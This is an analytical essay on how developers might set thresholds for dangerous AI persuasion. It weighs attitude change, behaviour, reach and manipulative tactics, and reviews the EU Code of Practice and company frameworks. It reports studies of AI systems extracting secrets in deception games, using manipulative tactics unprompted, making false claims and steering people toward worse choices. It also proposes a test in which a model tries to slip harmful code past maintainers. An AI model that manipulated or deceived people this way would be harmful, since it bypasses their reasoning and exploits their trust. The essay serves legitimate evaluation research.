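The main argument for anchoring a threshold on behaviour is that many of the feared harms require people to do something, such as vote, send money or run code. Attitude tests may also rank persuaders wrongly, based on the petition experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to learn about behaviour "urgently need to measure behavioural outcomes". Attitudes moved mostly among the unconvinced, while signing rose mostly among supporters, and a check they ran suggests that a ceiling on the attitude scale doesn't explain this difference.

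The eight strategies in the second experiment differed much more in their effects on attitudes than on signing. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, a more than tenfold difference, while the best strategy for getting signatures was only about one and a half times as effective as the worst. If models differ in the same way, a threshold based on attitudes could separate models that are about equally dangerous.

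However, signing a petition against nuclear weapons is also far from a catastrophe. In a better behavioural test, participants would lose something by giving in. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, describes a study in which 16,000 people played games of deception. They had a financial or other incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI, and the AI systems were superhuman at extracting it. Getting secrets out of people is closer to fraud or espionage than getting donations for Save the Children is, and it needn't involve any change of attitude.

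OpenAI's old idea of recording who enters a password on a fake login page has the same advantage. Researchers can run such tests ethically if the stakes are small and they explain the deception afterwards, but small stakes make the behavior they measure less like the real harm.

Durable attitude change is the natural measure for harms that build up slowly. Linch worries, for example, that AI persuasion could entrench preferences that people wouldn't have reached through better reflection. A shift that disappears by the following month would not have that effect. Participants' answers are also less influenced by politeness when they are collected several months later.

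Besides requiring so many participants, measuring lasting change takes so long that a model could be out of date before a ten-month follow-up ends. Developers could estimate the lasting effect by multiplying a new model's immediate effect by the retention of older models, but retention has varied too much for this to work well. It was 36–42% a month after political conversations with GPT-4o, while the effect of talking people out of conspiracy theories had not visibly declined after two months. For a model with an immediate effect of 12 points, these figures would imply a lasting effect of about 4 to 12 points.

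### How many people the model reaches

A threshold could instead depend on the estimated effect on a whole population, the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. The best argument for this is that reach varies far more than persuasive skill. If a campaign's chatbot gets 17% of voters to talk to it instead of 1.7%, its total effect increases tenfold, whereas switching from the worst to the best of the eight petition strategies increases it by less than 50%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage.

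A measure that includes reach is good for estimating the effect on an election, but bad for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A company can't measure reach before release, and reach can grow without any change to the model, for example when the company adds it to a popular app. Reach also matters little when an attacker picks the target, since someone who wants to fool a particular bank employee needs to reach only that employee.

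### Manipulation that fails

None of these measures detects unsuccessful manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), whose framework Google DeepMind's researchers build on, hold that trying to bypass someone's ability to reason wrongs them even if the attempt fails. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids this scrutiny by deceiving them.

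Measuring the process also has practical advantages. Akbulut and colleagues point out that developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release. They can do so without changing anyone's mind, which avoids most of the ethical problems.

A count of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is, since the model that used them in three times as many replies was not significantly more persuasive on policy. A threshold based on tactics could restrict a model that manipulates people ineffectively and miss one that persuades them with many factual claims. Manipulation is also hard to separate from persuasion with facts, because a model that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, some of them false, is giving people reasons, but more than anyone could check.

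The argument about process harm supports a rule against manipulation instead. Developers can forbid a model to manipulate people, just as they can forbid it to lie, and check how often it manipulates them anyway. Such a rule makes sense however weak the model is. A dangerous-capability threshold is for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, and a count of failed attempts is little help in deciding that.

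### Better than humans, or above a fixed number

Whichever measure a developer chooses, the threshold can be relative to humans ("more persuasive than an expert") or absolute ("an effect of at least ten points"). OpenAI's old levels were mostly relative, while Google DeepMind's critical level is absolute but has no numerical cutoff.

A relative threshold compares an AI with human persuaders. Societies already live with human persuaders, so an AI that is no better might seem to add little risk. The comparison also removes some bias, because participants have similar reasons to be polite to both. But the result depends on which humans the researchers recruit and what those humans may do. In the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat ordinary workers by 8.2 points but had no lead over coached debaters whose speed and message length it had to match. A company could report either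 result as the comparison with humans.

Relative thresholds also don't account for cost. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 in wages. An AI that was only half as persuasive as a canvasser might never come close to a "superhuman" threshold, but it could still do much more damage because its operator could afford far more conversations.

People also disagree about whether AI has already passed that threshold. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

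An absolute threshold tracks the harm more closely than a comparison with human persuaders does, because the harm depends on how many people act. But the same persuader gets different results on different issues and in different countries. In the election experiments, each chatbot moved preferences by roughly 1.4 points in the US and 5 in Canada, so similar systems would have crossed a three-point threshold in Canada but not in the US.

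Developers could reduce this problem by keeping the issues, instructions, control group and type of participant the same, and by testing the same old model alongside every new one. If the old model's effect falls from eight points to six, the participants have probably become harder to persuade, and the developer can allow for this. Developers should use the same old model for years, so that a series of small increases in persuasiveness can't go unnoticed.

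An absolute threshold is probably the better basis for the decision, with a comparison with human persuasion to check how much of the effect is new.

### One model, eight rules

Suppose a company tests a model and gets results similar to those of recent systems. The thresholds in the table are invented but plausible.

| Measure | Threshold | Model's result | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
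| Ratings | Beats 95% of human replies | 88% | No |
| Immediate attitude change | 10 points | 12 points | Yes |
| Attitude change after six months | 5 points | 2 points | No |
| Petition signing | 10 pp | 16 pp | Yes |
| Average shift across all voters | 0.5 points | 0.24 points | No |
| Manipulative replies without instructions to manipulate | 5% | 9% | Yes |
| Lead over expert humans | Above zero | 4 points | Yes |
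| Lead at human speed and length | Above zero | 0 points | No |

The average shift of 0.24 points assumes that 2% of voters talk to the model (0.02 × 12). If the company put the same model into an app where 10% of voters discussed the election with it, the average shift would be 1.2 points, putting the model over the threshold.

Some of these disagreements would disappear if the company moved the thresholds. If the threshold for lasting change were 1.5 points, the model would exceed the thresholds for both immediate and lasting change. But moving the thresholds can't help when the two measures rank models differently. Suppose a second model moves opinions by nine points at first and four points after six months. It falls below the ten-point threshold for immediate change, which the first model exceeds, but it would exceed any threshold for lasting change that the first model exceeds. The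 company therefore has to decide which kind of change it is worried about.

### The EU code and companies' frameworks

The most detailed official requirements come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in its final version on 10 July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the code's safety chapter developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

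The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a whole population, as in an election campaign, or one person with an important decision to make, such as an official. The definition focuses especially on multi-turn conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect.

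For each of the four risks, companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk, with at least one above the level the model has reached. Companies must define the tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, but may add its tendencies or estimates of the risk. A count of manipulative replies measures a tendency, and a population effect is an estimate of risk, so neither would be enough without a measure of capability. The chapter doesn't specify whether that measure should be a change in attitudes or in behaviour, or how large the change should be.

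A company can use other criteria for risks outside the four if tiers are unsuitable. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so a signatory can't avoid setting tiers for it by arguing that persuasion is too vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for manipulation, which seems to fall short of the code. The tiers may have been left out because companies can publish a shortened version of their framework, or OpenAI may be showing that it complies with the law in another way, which it can do because the code is voluntary.

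Other developers' commitments seem weaker than a threshold. Akbulut and colleagues mention that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have referred to harmful manipulation or related ideas in model cards or behaviour specifications. These references don't commit the companies to act if a model proves very persuasive. Google DeepMind's critical level does commit it to act, but it is unclear whether its criterion of "substantially" changing beliefs and behaviour can be measured.

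The European Commission chapter is more specific about how to test. It says evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and must try to get as much out of it as a malicious user could. This makes a large difference for persuasion. In the study by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, which is good evidence about the released product but doesn't show how persuasive the model would be without its safeguards.

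The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Companies could measure attitudes or petition signing in that time, but they could not follow up after a month. They must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, and could account for the missing follow-up there by assuming that most of the immediate effect lasts until they have evidence that it fades.

Signatories have to keep monitoring their models after release. User feedback is one suggested method, but it would probably be of little use here. In the decision experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, at least three-quarters of people called an adviser helpful even when it was steering them towards a worse option.

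### Testing in stages

One way to combine the measures is to run cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only on models that score high on the cheap ones. Under the code, companies similarly run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, during development. The results can trigger a fuller assessment, though companies must also do a full assessment before release. The code does not assign measures of persuasion to these stages, so any assignment is an inference from the evidence.

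An obvious approach is to screen with automated tests and immediate attitude change, then base the decision on behaviour and delayed attitudes. Automated tests can't replace human participants in the final stage. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* calls randomised controlled trials the "gold standard" for measuring influence on behaviour.

Screening models by their effect on attitudes might let through those that are best at getting people to act. Suppose that models' effects on attitudes and actions follow a normal distribution and correlate at .5, about the highest value consistent with the petition experiments. Then about one in six of the models in the top tenth for getting people to act would be in the bottom half for changing attitudes. If the correlation is .09, the estimate from those experiments, more than four in ten would be. A low screening threshold would avoid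 this, but recent leading models all change attitudes a good deal when used to persuade, so nearly all of them would need the full tests anyway.

Screening would also save little money. At £12 an hour, a 20-minute session costs £4 per person, so a petition test with 2,500 people would cost about £10,000 in payments to participants. Writing and checking the tests would cost more, but this is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. It would make more sense to test behaviour before every major release and use attitude tests for the many versions produced during training.

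Only the follow-up has to wait, so a company could release a model to a limited group of users at first and widen access once it knows how long the effects last. The code lists gradual release as an example of a safety measure. This approach doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because the company can't take them back if the follow-up results are bad. For those models, the decision would have to rest on the behavioural tests and a large safety margin.

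Even a careful staged test would miss some dangers. Someone else could train the model to be more persuasive after release, as researchers did with a small Llama model. Paid volunteers who chat for ten minutes are also unlike people who have confided in an AI companion for a year. A sample of a few thousand may include too few vulnerable people to show that they respond differently.

The attempt to fool the open-source maintainer needs another test. A company could hire experienced maintainers to review code for a fictional project, have the model try to get harmful changes past them, and pay them for each harmful change they reject. Even a few successes by the model would matter, whatever its average effect on political opinions.
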